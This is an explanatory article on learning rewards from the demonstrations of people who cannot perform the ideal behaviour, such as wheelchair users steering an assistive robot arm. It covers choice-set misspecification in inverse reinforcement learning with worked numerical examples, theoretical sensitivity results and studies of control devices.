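# Learning rewards from demonstrations when the demonstrator could not have done better

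## What does a reward learner compare a demonstration with?

Reward learning methods infer what a person wants a machine to do by watching what the person does, so that nobody has to write the goal down as a formula. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person who uses a joystick to steer an assistive robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The user wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. A skilled operator could manage this, but the arm has many joints to coordinate, and the best this user can do is keep the cup from turning over. Some coffee spills on every attempt, so the arm's software has only a few recordings of a tilted cup to learn from. The recordings alone cannot show whether the user wanted the cup tilted or could do no better, because that depends on what else this user could have done.

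### From a demonstration to a reward

A trajectory is the sequence of the arm's states and actions in one attempt at a task, meaning where the joints were at each moment and which command came next. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show how the task should go. A reward function is a rule that gives higher scores to trajectories that better serve the person's wishes.

Many methods build the score from features and weights. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as how far the cup tilts or how long the trip takes. Weights set how much each feature raises or lowers the score. The score is r(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ), where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values and θ is the list of weights. The designer usually chooses the features in advance, and the robot learns the weights. A large negative weight on tilt, for example,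 describes someone who wants the cup kept upright.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for those weights. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function on which that behaviour would score well, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for the behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000, and the method has since been used outside research. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips.

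The problem has no unique solution. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if every weight is zero, all trajectories score the same and any behaviour is optimal. Early methods chose a reward under which the demonstration beat every alternative by a clear margin. Real demonstrations are too erratic for that because people slip and hesitate, so from about 2007 researchers turned to probabilistic methods.

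The probabilistic version uses Bayesian updating. The robot starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate list of weights before any demonstration. For each candidate, it then computes a likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrated trajectory would be if the person had those weights. It multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the robot's revised estimate, in which probability has shifted toward the candidates that made the demonstration more likely.

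So a good deal rides on the likelihood. The usual formula is this:

P(ξ | θ, C) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), with the sum running over every ξ′ in C

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with weights θ, choosing from the set of trajectories C, produces the trajectory ξ. The numerator depends only on the trajectory the person produced, and increases with its reward. The denominator, or normalising sum, adds up the same quantity for every trajectory in C, including the one the person chose. Dividing by this sum turns the numerator into a probability. A person who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational, which means they are more likely to choose better options but not certain to choose any of them.

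The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose C holds just two trajectories, and one scores a point more than the other. With β at 0, the person is equally likely to take either one. With β at 1, the person takes the better trajectory 73% of the time, and with β at 5, more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches a rule that the demonstration must score at least as high as everything else in C. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, so that the model can represent a person who is careful about one thing and careless about another.

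A low β only partly accounts for clumsy users. The formula treats a spill by someone who wants the cup upright as an accident, and for any β above zero it still makes each upright trajectory in C more likely than each tilted one. But a user who cannot hold the cup upright with this joystick will never produce an upright trajectory, however many times they try. β describes the scatter in a person's choices among the options they have, so lowering it does not account for options they lack. Setting β to zero would remove the false inference, but only because a demonstration would then carry no information about the reward.

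The exponential form has several independent justifications. Ziebart and colleagues derive it by finding the distribution over paths that matches the average features of the demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible. Economists derive the same expression from models of discrete choice, in which each person picks the best option but the observer cannot see part of each option's value, so the choices look random. Rawat and Rust show that if the unseen parts follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities take the exponential form. These arguments support the shape of the formula but do not determine which trajectories belong in C.

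C matters a great deal. In the earlier example, with two trajectories that score 0 and 1 and β at 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. If C also contains a third trajectory with a score of 2, the probability that the person picks the same trajectory drops to 24%, even though the person, the demonstration and the reward are unchanged. The robot observes ξ but not C, so somebody has to assume what C contains.

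### Feedback as a choice from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the clearest account of what C stands for. Its "reward-rational choice" framework treats every kind of feedback a person gives a robot as a choice from a set of options, made approximately in line with the reward. To interpret the feedback, the designer has to specify the set of options and a "grounding function", which translates each option into robot trajectories so that the reward function can score it.

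Even switching a robot off can be treated as a choice between trajectories. The person could press the off button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing it corresponds to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. The robot can therefore treat the press as a preference for the halted trajectory over the full one, and use the same likelihood for it as for any other choice. Jeon and colleagues give similar translations for spoken instructions, for a shove that corrects the arm's path, and even for the state in which people have left a room.

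In some cases the set is explicit. When a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better, C contains those two. When a person gives a demonstration, nobody lists the options, so the designer has to guess what C contains. Jeon and colleagues call such a set implicit. They see an advantage in it, because the person searches a space of possibilities too large to display, and a risk, because the designer may get the set wrong and the robot may then infer a worse reward.

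Jeon and colleagues describe the options for a demonstration as all the trajectories that the person could have demonstrated, but their formula uses Ξ, the set of all trajectories. The two sets are the same only if the person can demonstrate any trajectory. Current work follows the same convention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* takes its trajectories from the space of all trajectories, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which adopts the framework of Jeon and colleagues, notes that a highly rational person's demonstration implies a preference for it over any alternative trajectory.

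*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) distinguishes two choice sets. The real choice set contains the trajectories that the person could have performed and knew they could perform. The assumed choice set contains the trajectories that the learner's model supposes the person chose among. The person chooses from the real set, but the robot updates its estimate of the reward as though they had chosen from the assumed one. The sets may differ because the person was unable to perform a trajectory, or because they didn't notice one they could have performed. The paper also distinguishes the assumed choice set from the robot's own action space, which is the set of actions the robot can take. The assumed choice set is a hypothesis about the human, even if a programmer copies it from the robot's specification.

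They also observe that the robot can detect some mismatches. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the robot has observed something its model rules out, and it can stop and fall back on a safe default. But the robot cannot detect an overly generous set this way. If the assumed set contains everything the robot can do, it will contain whatever the person makes the robot do. The coffee user's tilted trajectory is in that set, along with all the upright ones, so observing it does not reveal the mismatch.

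Economists have long used a principle, revealed preference, that rules out this kind of comparison. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) tentatively credits it to Paul Samuelson and states that if someone chooses x when they could have chosen y, it is reasonable to infer that they like x at least as well as y. Border remarks that a bare statement of preference always invites the question "Prefer it to what?" In the formal definition, x is revealed preferred to y only if the person chose x on some occasion when y was also available.

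An economist compares a shopper's purchase with the other bundles of goods the shopper could have afforded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* explains that the economist multiplies the goods bought by their prices to find what the shopper spent, assumes that this was the whole budget, and infers that the shopper preferred the purchase only to bundles that would have cost the same or less. If a shopper spends £10 on bread and cheese, the economist learns nothing about whether they would have preferred a £50 ham. Prices and receipts constrain the economist's assumptions, but a reward learner has no comparable record of what a particular demonstrator can do with a joystick.

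### Why the assumed set usually holds everything the robot can do

Jonnavittula and Losey say that existing methods often let the assumed set include every demonstration consistent with the robot's dynamics, the laws of motion that determine where each command takes it. This choice follows from how people compute the normalising sum, and nobody seems to have defended it as a theory of human ability.

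Ziebart and colleagues developed their method on taxi routes. They collected GPS data from 25 cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 segments. The number of possible paths through such a network grows exponentially with their length, so no program can list them all. The algorithm uses planning instead, starting from the places where a path can end and working backwards. At each junction it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the turns that the network allows. The program needs a model of which actions exist in each state and where they lead. C is whatever that model permits, so the designer never writes it down.

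This is fair for taxi drivers, who can take almost any street on the map, so the network describes their options as well as the learner's. For the experiment, though, the team replaced the class of all paths with a smaller, fixed class of reasonably good ones, mainly to speed up the computation and also to limit routes that go round in circles. Neither reason concerns what drivers can do, but the substitution shows that the team was free to choose C.

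For a robot arm, working from the dynamics is still convenient but harder to justify. An engineer can look up the arm's joint limits and measure how it responds to each command. No data sheet lists the user's limits, and Jonnavittula and Losey stress that physical and control limitations differ greatly from one user to the next. A planner that works from the arm's dynamics will count every motion the motors can produce as an alternative to the demonstration, even if nobody could steer the arm through it with a joystick.

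Planning also becomes impractical when the states are continuous and the physics is uncertain, as when a robot handles unfamiliar objects. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call the normalising sum the main computational challenge for this class of methods. They estimate it by sampling, so that they don't need a model of the dynamics. The physical robot runs trajectories under its own controller, and the program adds up their exponentiated rewards, dividing each by the probability that the controller would produce that trajectory. The comparison set therefore consists largely of things the robot has done itself.

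The sampler also favours trajectories with high reward under the current guess, because these contribute most to the sum and sampling them makes the estimate more accurate. Finn and colleagues therefore keep improving the controller on that guess during learning. This is efficient when the demonstrator is as capable as the robot. But with the coffee user, as soon as the current guess favours an upright cup, the robot practises carrying the cup upright, gets good at it, and adds those practice runs to the sum as if they were options the user had passed over.

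## How do trajectories out of the person's reach change the inferred reward?

In a simplified version of the coffee task, the arm has only four possible trajectories, which carry the cup at a tilt of 0, 20, 60 or 90 degrees, where 0 is upright and 90 empties the cup. The user can manage only 60 or 90, and demonstrates 60. The robot considers two candidate rewards. Under "upright", a trajectory's reward is minus its tilt divided by 90, so an upright cup gets 0 and an emptied one gets −1. Under "spill", the reward is the tilt divided by 90. The robot starts with equal probability on each, and β is 5.

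| Tilt | Can the user do it? | exp(βr) under "upright" | exp(βr) under "spill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | no | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 20° | no | 0.329 | 3.0 |
| 60° | yes | 0.036 | 28.0 |
| 90° | yes | 0.007 | 148.4 |
| Sum over 60° and 90° | | 0.042 | 176.4 |
| Sum over all four | | 1.372 | 180.5 |

Suppose first that the robot knows the real choice set, in which 60 degrees is the less tilted of two options. Someone who wants the cup upright would then show 60 degrees with probability 0.036/0.042, or about 84%. Someone who wants a spill would show it about 16% of the time. The priors are equal, so the robot sensibly assigns 84% probability to "upright".

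If the robot instead assumes that all four tilts were available, the normalising sum under "upright" rises from 0.042 to 1.372, because this reward favours the two tilts the user cannot manage. The probability of showing 60 degrees then drops to 2.6%. Under "spill", the sum barely changes and the probability stays near 16%. The robot therefore becomes 86% confident that the user wants the coffee spilled.

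More demonstrations make this worse. If the user shows 60 degrees three times, the robot with the real set assigns 99.3% probability to "upright", while the robot with the assumed set assigns 99.5% to "spill".

### The penalty that each demonstration carries

The likelihood formula gives a general rule for this error. Call the real choice set R and the assumed set A, and suppose that A contains everything in R. The numerator of the likelihood is exp(β r(ξ)) whichever set the robot uses, so only the normalising sums differ:

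P(ξ | θ, A) = P(ξ | θ, R) × q(θ), where q(θ) = Σ exp(β r(ξ′)) over R ÷ Σ exp(β r(ξ′)) over A

The factor q(θ) is itself a probability. Imagine a person with weights θ who really could perform everything in A. Then q(θ) is the chance that this freer person would still choose something inside R. Each demonstration multiplies in one such factor, so after N demonstrations:

posterior assuming A ∝ posterior assuming R × q(θ)^N

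In the coffee example, someone with full control who wanted the cup upright would almost never tilt it by 60 degrees or more (q = 0.042/1.372, or about 0.031), but someone who wanted a spill nearly always would (q = 176.4/180.5, or about 0.977). Each demonstration is valid evidence for "upright" at odds of about 5.3 to 1, but the penalty favours "spill" by about 32 to 1, so the combined odds are roughly 6 to 1 for "spill".

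With each demonstration, the robot lowers the probability of every reward under which a less constrained person would have acted differently. More data doesn't correct this error, because it comes from how the robot interprets each demonstration rather than from chance. The penalty also grows with the length of the task. If a trip has three stretches and the user picks a tilt separately on each, the factors multiply, and one recording of the trip distorts the inferred reward as much as three recordings of a single stretch.

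Extra options distort the inferred reward only if q(θ) differs between candidate rewards, because a factor common to all of them cancels when the robot rescales the posterior. Suppose the robot wrongly adds a tilt of 75 degrees to the real set. That option lies midway between the two real ones, so q is 0.73 under both rewards and the robot remains 84% confident in "upright". Adding an unreachable mirror image of each real trajectory, such as the same tilts on a route round the other side of the table, would halve both likelihoods and also leave the posterior unchanged. Motions that no candidate reward favours, such as throwing the cup across the room, keep q close to 1 under every candidate. The robot can therefore include thousands of such impossible trajectories without changing its conclusion much, but two that the user would have strongly preferred to perform are enough to mislead it.

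Including trajectories the person cannot reach can also improve the inference. Suppose a skilled user wants to keep a cup upright, but a stiff joystick limits the tilt to 0 or 20 degrees. The user demonstrates 0. If the robot considers only those two tilts, it is 75% confident in "upright". If it also considers 60 and 90 degrees, it is 99% confident, because it wrongly assumes the user could have chosen those tilts and rejected them. This is the same mistake as before, but here it makes the robot more confident in the correct reward.

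### Which way the weights move

Many programs don't compare a short list of candidates. They adjust the weights a little at a time in whatever direction makes the demonstration more probable. For a linear reward, θ · Φ(ξ), differentiating the logarithm of the likelihood gives that direction:

gradient = β × (Φ(ξ) − average of Φ over C, each trajectory weighted by its probability under the current θ)

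*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) expresses the same gradient as the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. The weight on a feature goes up if the demonstration has more of that feature than the average alternative, and down if it has less.

When the weights start at zero, every trajectory is equally probable, so the average is unweighted. In the real set, the average tilt is 75 degrees. The user showed 60, which is 15 degrees below average, so the weight on tilt becomes negative and the robot starts to learn that tilting is bad. In the assumed set, the average is 42.5 degrees, so the same demonstration is 17.5 degrees above average and the weight becomes positive.

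With the assumed set, the adjustment stops when the model's average tilt reaches 60 degrees, at a weight of about +0.27 on the scale where "spill" is +1. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the appeal of stopping there. A robot whose behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations earns the same reward as the demonstrator under any linear reward, including the unknown true one. That guarantee is valuable when the demonstrator is an expert, but here it means that the robot spills as much as the coffee user did.

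Overestimating a person's ability does not always flip the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose a slightly better user can manage 20, 60 or 90 degrees and shows 20. This is well below the assumed average of 42.5, so the robot still favours "upright", with 93% confidence instead of the 98% it would have with the user's real set. The sign flips when the person's best attempt falls on the wrong side of the assumed average. A robot that makes a single assumption about what users can do will therefore infer roughly the right reward from skilled people and the opposite reward from less skilled people.

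When the reward has several features, the robot can infer the wrong sign for some weights and the right sign for others. Freedman and colleagues give an example on a grid partly covered in lava, where the true reward penalises both lava and time. The simulated person has only two poor paths available and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contains these paths and some shorter ones that cross just as much lava. The robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long journeys. With a different assumed set, where the demonstrated path is the longest and crosses the most lava, the robot gets both signs wrong.

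### Copying the limitation and reversing the preference

Of the four tilts, "upright" favours 0 degrees and "spill" favours 90, so neither reward makes the demonstrated 60 degrees the best. The robot therefore picks whichever reward makes the demonstration less surprising. If it picks "spill", it has reversed the user's preference, and it will maximise that reward by tipping the cup to 90 degrees, which is worse than anything the user showed it.

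The result is different if the robot also considers a third candidate, "hold at 60", which subtracts a point for every 90 degrees the tilt differs from 60 degrees. If the robot starts with equal priors and assumes the person could have chosen any of the four tilts, one demonstration gives this candidate 81% of the probability, "spill" 17% and "upright" 3%. After three demonstrations, "hold at 60" has 99%. The robot then carries the cup at 60 degrees because it has mistaken the user's limitation for a goal.

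Jonnavittula and Losey say that robots which ignore a user's limits learn to match the demonstrated behaviour, including any spills. But in their own example with two candidate rewards, where the user can do no better than spill 75% of the coffee, the robot infers that the user wanted to spill it. The robot tends towards copying if some candidate reward makes the demonstration optimal within the assumed set of trajectories, and may reverse the preference if none does. Reversal is the more dangerous error, since a copying robot does no worse than its teacher. A richer family of rewards protects against reversal but makes copying harder to spot as an error.

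The copying robot's mistake won't show up in its predictions. "Hold at 60" gives the user's actual behaviour a probability of 75%, far more than either alternative does, and the user will keep tilting the cup by about 60 degrees. What the user wanted is a hidden variable. Steinhardt and Evans point out on the AI Alignment Forum that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but this doesn't ensure that it infers hidden variables correctly.

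Using the real choice set removes the false evidence but does not fully determine the reward. If the robot knows that only 60 and 90 were possible, "upright" and "hold at 60" tie at 46% each, with 9% for "spill". Both rewards score 60 above 90 by the same amount, and the user had no chance to show which angle they would choose if 0 were also possible.

### Why a lower β does not correct the error

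Since β cannot stand in for options that the user lacks, lowering it only makes the robot read less into each demonstration. In the coffee example this has the following effect after one demonstration:

| β | Confidence in "upright", real set | Confidence in "spill", all four tilts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% |
| 10 | 97% | 97% |

Lowering β moves the robot's confidence closer to 50%, whether its answer is right or wrong. It never moves that confidence to the other side of 50%, because β multiplies the whole gradient and cannot change its sign at the starting point. More demonstrations also undo the caution. At β = 0.1, the robot still becomes 86% sure of "spill", but after 46 demonstrations instead of one.

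If the robot can choose the size of the weights θ as well as their direction, changing β has even less effect. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and θ, so halving β doubles the best-fitting weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to show that a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes behaves exactly like one with a rescaled reward. A wrong β is therefore one of the least harmful mistakes a designer can make, and adjusting β is not the way to correct the inferred reward.

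Giving different observations different values of β is easier to justify. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for language models trained on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. It notes that the usual model treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, even when the cause is a systematic bias, and it adjusts β so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. This can work when the data also contain sounder judgements to rely on. The coffee user's limitation affects every demonstration, so there are no sounder ones to weight more heavily.

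### How much error can a learner tolerate?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere, and a wrong choice set is one such error. Several papers study how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Their answers depend heavily on what counts as a small error in the model and in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for the Boltzmann-rational model. They assume unlimited data and describe behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner is sure to find a reward with the right optimal policies if, in every state, the actions the person takes most often are the truly optimal ones. The person may otherwise be noisy in almost any pattern. This condition allows many slips, but it excludes the coffee user, who never produces the optimal tilt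 of 0 degrees. If the learner must also rank all the other policies correctly, its model can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the person deviates from that assumption at all.

These conditions are all-or-nothing, so they leave open whether a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can give a badly wrong one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet the learner infers a reward with a squared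 error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recording, and Hong and colleagues consider it too contrived to be likely in practice.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a result that doesn't depend on a contrived person. It measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. For any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a distance of almost 1. This is because someone who cares very slightly about keeping the cup upright and someone who cares very slightly about spilling it both act almost at random, so they behave nearly alike despite having opposite goals. In a longer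 version, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate concede that the proof only shows a problem for such near-indifferent rewards, which may be rare. The coffee user isn't near-indifferent, and the inference in that example fails for a different reason.

Skalse and Abate's result on dynamics is closer to the coffee user's difficulty, because a learner that plans with the arm's dynamics is in effect using the wrong transition probabilities for this user. They prove that any error in those probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. As an invented example, suppose the learner believes that a certain command keeps the cup level 90% of the time. A reward of +1,000 for a level cup and −9,000 for a spill then averages to zero, so the learner cannot tell from behaviour whether the user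 has this reward or is completely indifferent. If the true figure is 89%, the same reward averages −100, and a user with this reward would avoid the command.

People are unlikely to have a reward like that, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards the learner considers might avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. A learner with a single weight on tilt is already restricted in this way. The theorem is best read as a limit on what can be guaranteed for unrestricted rewards, not as an estimate of how often the problem occurs. The coffee example shows that restriction alone is not enough, because the robot had only two rewards to choose between and still picked the wrong one.

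Hong and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward weights. They assume that the likelihood is strongly log-concave in the weights, which roughly means that it has a single, well-defined peak. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, where c measures how sharp the peak is. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit.

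When the choice set is too large, this divergence equals −log q(θ) at the true reward. In the coffee example it is −log 0.031, or about 3.5, whereas for someone who wanted a spill it would be 0.02. The error in the model is therefore small only if a person with the true reward would rarely have chosen the extra options. If the weight on tilt can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, the example meets the log-concavity condition with c at about 0.37, and the bound on the squared error is about 19. The squared distance between two such weights is at most 4, so the bound holds but does not rule out any weight in the range.

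Another objection to the bound, from Skalse and Abate, is that the distance between two lists of weights is a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on one instead of the other. They also object that the proof assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and does not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a navigation task where log-concavity fails. Their assumptions exclude rewards that cannot be distinguished by observing behaviour, which explains why they conclude that slightly wrong dynamics cause only modest errors while Skalse and Abate find that the errors can be enormous.

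More recent work looks for weaker assumptions that still give guarantees. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires only that some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. That covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but not the coffee user. To explain why someone with full control would never hold the cup at 0 or 20 degrees, a reward must rank those tilts below 60 degrees, which makes it very different from the true reward, "upright". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that behaviour stays fixed and infers rewards from people who are still improving. This suits a user who spills less with practice better than one permanently limited by their hands or joystick.

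Experimental results are less severe than the worst-case theorems, but they confirm that the learner's model of the person matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one case, a short-sighted simulated person headed for a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond their planning horizon, and the learner inferred from this that the two were worth about the same.

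Hong and colleagues tested their bound with human players on Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the way people flew. Ten people supplied flights, and the team trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so assuming they were near-optimal pilots could lead the learner to put the pad in the wrong place. The team then changed the learner's model of the player step by step, from a near-optimal pilot towards the program that imitated the human players. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake. But the experiment relied on a good imitation of the players, which the team could build because it already had their flights and knew where the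 pad was.

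## What stops people from showing a robot what they want?

In the four-tilt example, the user simply could not demonstrate two of the tilts. When a real user cannot demonstrate a trajectory, the easiest cause to trace is the control device, which the person must use to turn the motion they have in mind into the motion the robot records.

### One or two motions at a time

A robot hand has six degrees of freedom, meaning independent directions in which it can move: it can shift along three axes and turn about each of them. The gripper adds a seventh control. People with severe motor impairments often have to operate such an arm with a device that commands far fewer. A sip-and-puff device measures the pressure of the user's breath and commands one degree of freedom at a time. A joystick typically commands two. The designer therefore divides the robot's controls into control modes, and the device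 commands only the current mode until the user switches to another. Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues (2026), in *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning*, give this example:

| Mode | Sip-and-puff | Joystick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shift along x | shift along x and y |
| 2 | shift along y | shift along z, turn about z |
| 3 | shift along z | turn about x and y |
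| 4 | turn about x | gripper |
| 5 | turn about y | – |
| 6 | turn about z | – |
| 7 | gripper | – |

With the sip-and-puff, a soft puff moves the arm one way in the current mode, and a soft sip moves it the other way. A hard puff switches to the next mode and a hard sip to the previous one, so getting from mode 1 to mode 4 takes three hard puffs.

Together the modes cover every control, so the user can still bring the cup to the same positions and angles. But the user cannot combine motions from different modes. If z is vertical, the joystick user can slide the cup diagonally across the table but cannot move it diagonally upwards or tip it while lifting it. The sip-and-puff user cannot move the cup diagonally at all.

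Suppose the cup has to travel one metre along x and one metre along y. The diagonal is 1.41 metres long, but every sip-and-puff route is at least 2 metres. Splitting each metre into ten steps keeps the cup within about 7 centimetres of the diagonal, but it requires 19 mode switches and the path is still 2 metres long. A learner that assumes the user could have taken the diagonal will judge every reward that favours short routes to be less likely, because a user with such a reward should have taken it.

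Which trajectories the user can't demonstrate also depends on how the designer assigns the modes. In the scheme above, shifting the hand doesn't change its angle, so carrying a cup level is fairly easy. A smooth pour is impossible with the sip-and-puff because the hand has to shift and tip at the same time. If each mode drove a single joint instead, bending the elbow would tip the cup, and the user could no longer carry it level.

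In a pilot study reported in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) gave a joystick and a head array (switches that the user presses with the head) the same restricted set of commands as a sip-and-puff. People then performed about equally on all three devices, and worse on the joystick and head array than with those devices' usual commands. So a learner needs both the type of device and the assignment of commands to motions to infer what a person can do.

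Switching modes takes time and attention. On the common commercial sip-and-puff that *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes, the modes scroll past on a screen, and the user waits for the right one and exhales to select it. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall recorded two people with spinal cord injuries using a sip-and-puff to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The first had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years. She succeeded twice, with 34 and 49 mode switches, in 119 and 167 seconds. The second, who did not use a powered wheelchair, made 135 and 126 switches in 455 and 528 seconds. He hit things eleven times and succeeded once. An estimate of ability based on the first participant would badly overstate what the second could do with the same device.

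Designers can also change which motions a simple device commands. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a program on recordings of a task so that each joystick direction moves a useful combination of joints. In their pouring example, one direction moves the cup while keeping it level and the other tips it. Participants completed eating and cooking tasks more efficiently this way. However, Losey and colleagues aim to guarantee only that users can move between states that appear in the recordings. A motion that nobody recorded may be harder to produce than with ordinary modes.

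Richer input devices can also help people show a robot what they want. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) uses electrical signals from the muscles to control a mobile robot at home.

### How the device changes the demonstration

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating the same tasks. Eight people taught a robot arm by guiding it with their hands, by using a joystick, and by moving a hand in front of a tracking sensor. The tasks were to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three layouts, which gave 168 demonstrations in total. The robot then replayed each demonstration in its original layout, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the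 average length of a demonstration.

| | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

The differences in time are much clearer than the differences in success. Each cable figure comes from only 16 demonstrations, so the gap between 58% and 49% is about one and a half demonstrations. The joystick did best on the peg, which the gripper approaches from above with little turning. It was comparatively slow on tasks where people had to break a continuous movement into separate shifts and turns.

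The number of degrees of freedom cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the gesture system follows the hand in all six at once and still produced the slowest demonstrations. Its users struggled with unreliable tracking and fine changes of angle.

Vanc and colleagues measured whether a recording worked when the robot repeated it, and did not infer any rewards. The participants knew that the goal was to wrap the cable in at least two full loops, and most of the failures came from slipping grips, poor alignment or unfinished wrapping rather than from misunderstanding the task. A reward learner that assumed the participants had freely chosen these results could conclude that they preferred loosely wrapped cables.

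Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, went on to train policies from the demonstrations. They describe a recorded action as the product of two stages. The person first chooses an action using an internal policy, and the device then alters it in a way particular to that device. A joystick-style controller, for instance, makes straight lines easy. For a reward learner, the person's real choice set can therefore contain only actions that the device can produce.

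One person supplied all the training data so that differences between people would not affect the comparison. After practising equally with three methods, this person gave 100 demonstrations of each task with each method. The methods were guiding the arm by hand, using a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a one-handed controller for all six degrees of freedom. The team trained a separate policy on each set of demonstrations and gave it 20 test trials, half of them in conditions unlike the training data. Hand guiding produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but the worst for pressing the pump on a bottle of sanitiser. The person had pressed hard enough, but the recording held only the positions of the hand and not its force, so the robot failed when it first repeated the motion. The team's correction got the pump to work but made the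 recorded actions jerky.

Combining hand-guided and virtual-reality demonstrations raised success by 20% on average over policies trained on one method alone. For the glass, the mixed policy reached 75%, five percentage points above the best hand-guided policy, a difference of one trial in 20. In a separate study of 12 students, participants needed less practice with hand guiding and found it less frustrating, but most would choose a controller for large-scale data collection because moving the arm is tiring. This physical effort matters more for assistive robots, since many of the people who need one cannot push an arm.

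The picture on the operator's screen affects the demonstrations too. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 novices used hand tracking to steer a simulated robot hand and put a mug in a box. One group saw the hand in its real shape, which hides part of the scene. Another saw only coloured dots at the fingertips and joints. A third saw the same dots, but with colour only on the thumb and index finger. Each group made 600 attempts. The first group succeeded 320 times, the second 352 times and the third 441 times.

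With the same task and controls, success rates ranged from 53% to 74% depending on the display. But each group had only six people, and individual success rates in the first group had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The coloured dots also brightened near the mug, so the improvement could come from that cue as well as from the clearer view.

The team then trained each policy on 100 successful demonstrations. When the policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene, demonstrations from the third group gave the worst results of the three groups, with 46% success within 400 time steps. When it received the positions of the dots and the mug instead, they gave the best results, with 57%, but led by only one percentage point. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the operator's display and the policy's input together. If the learner cannot observe the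 cues an operator relies on, the operator's consistent behaviour may look erratic in its data.

### Commands the person did not mean

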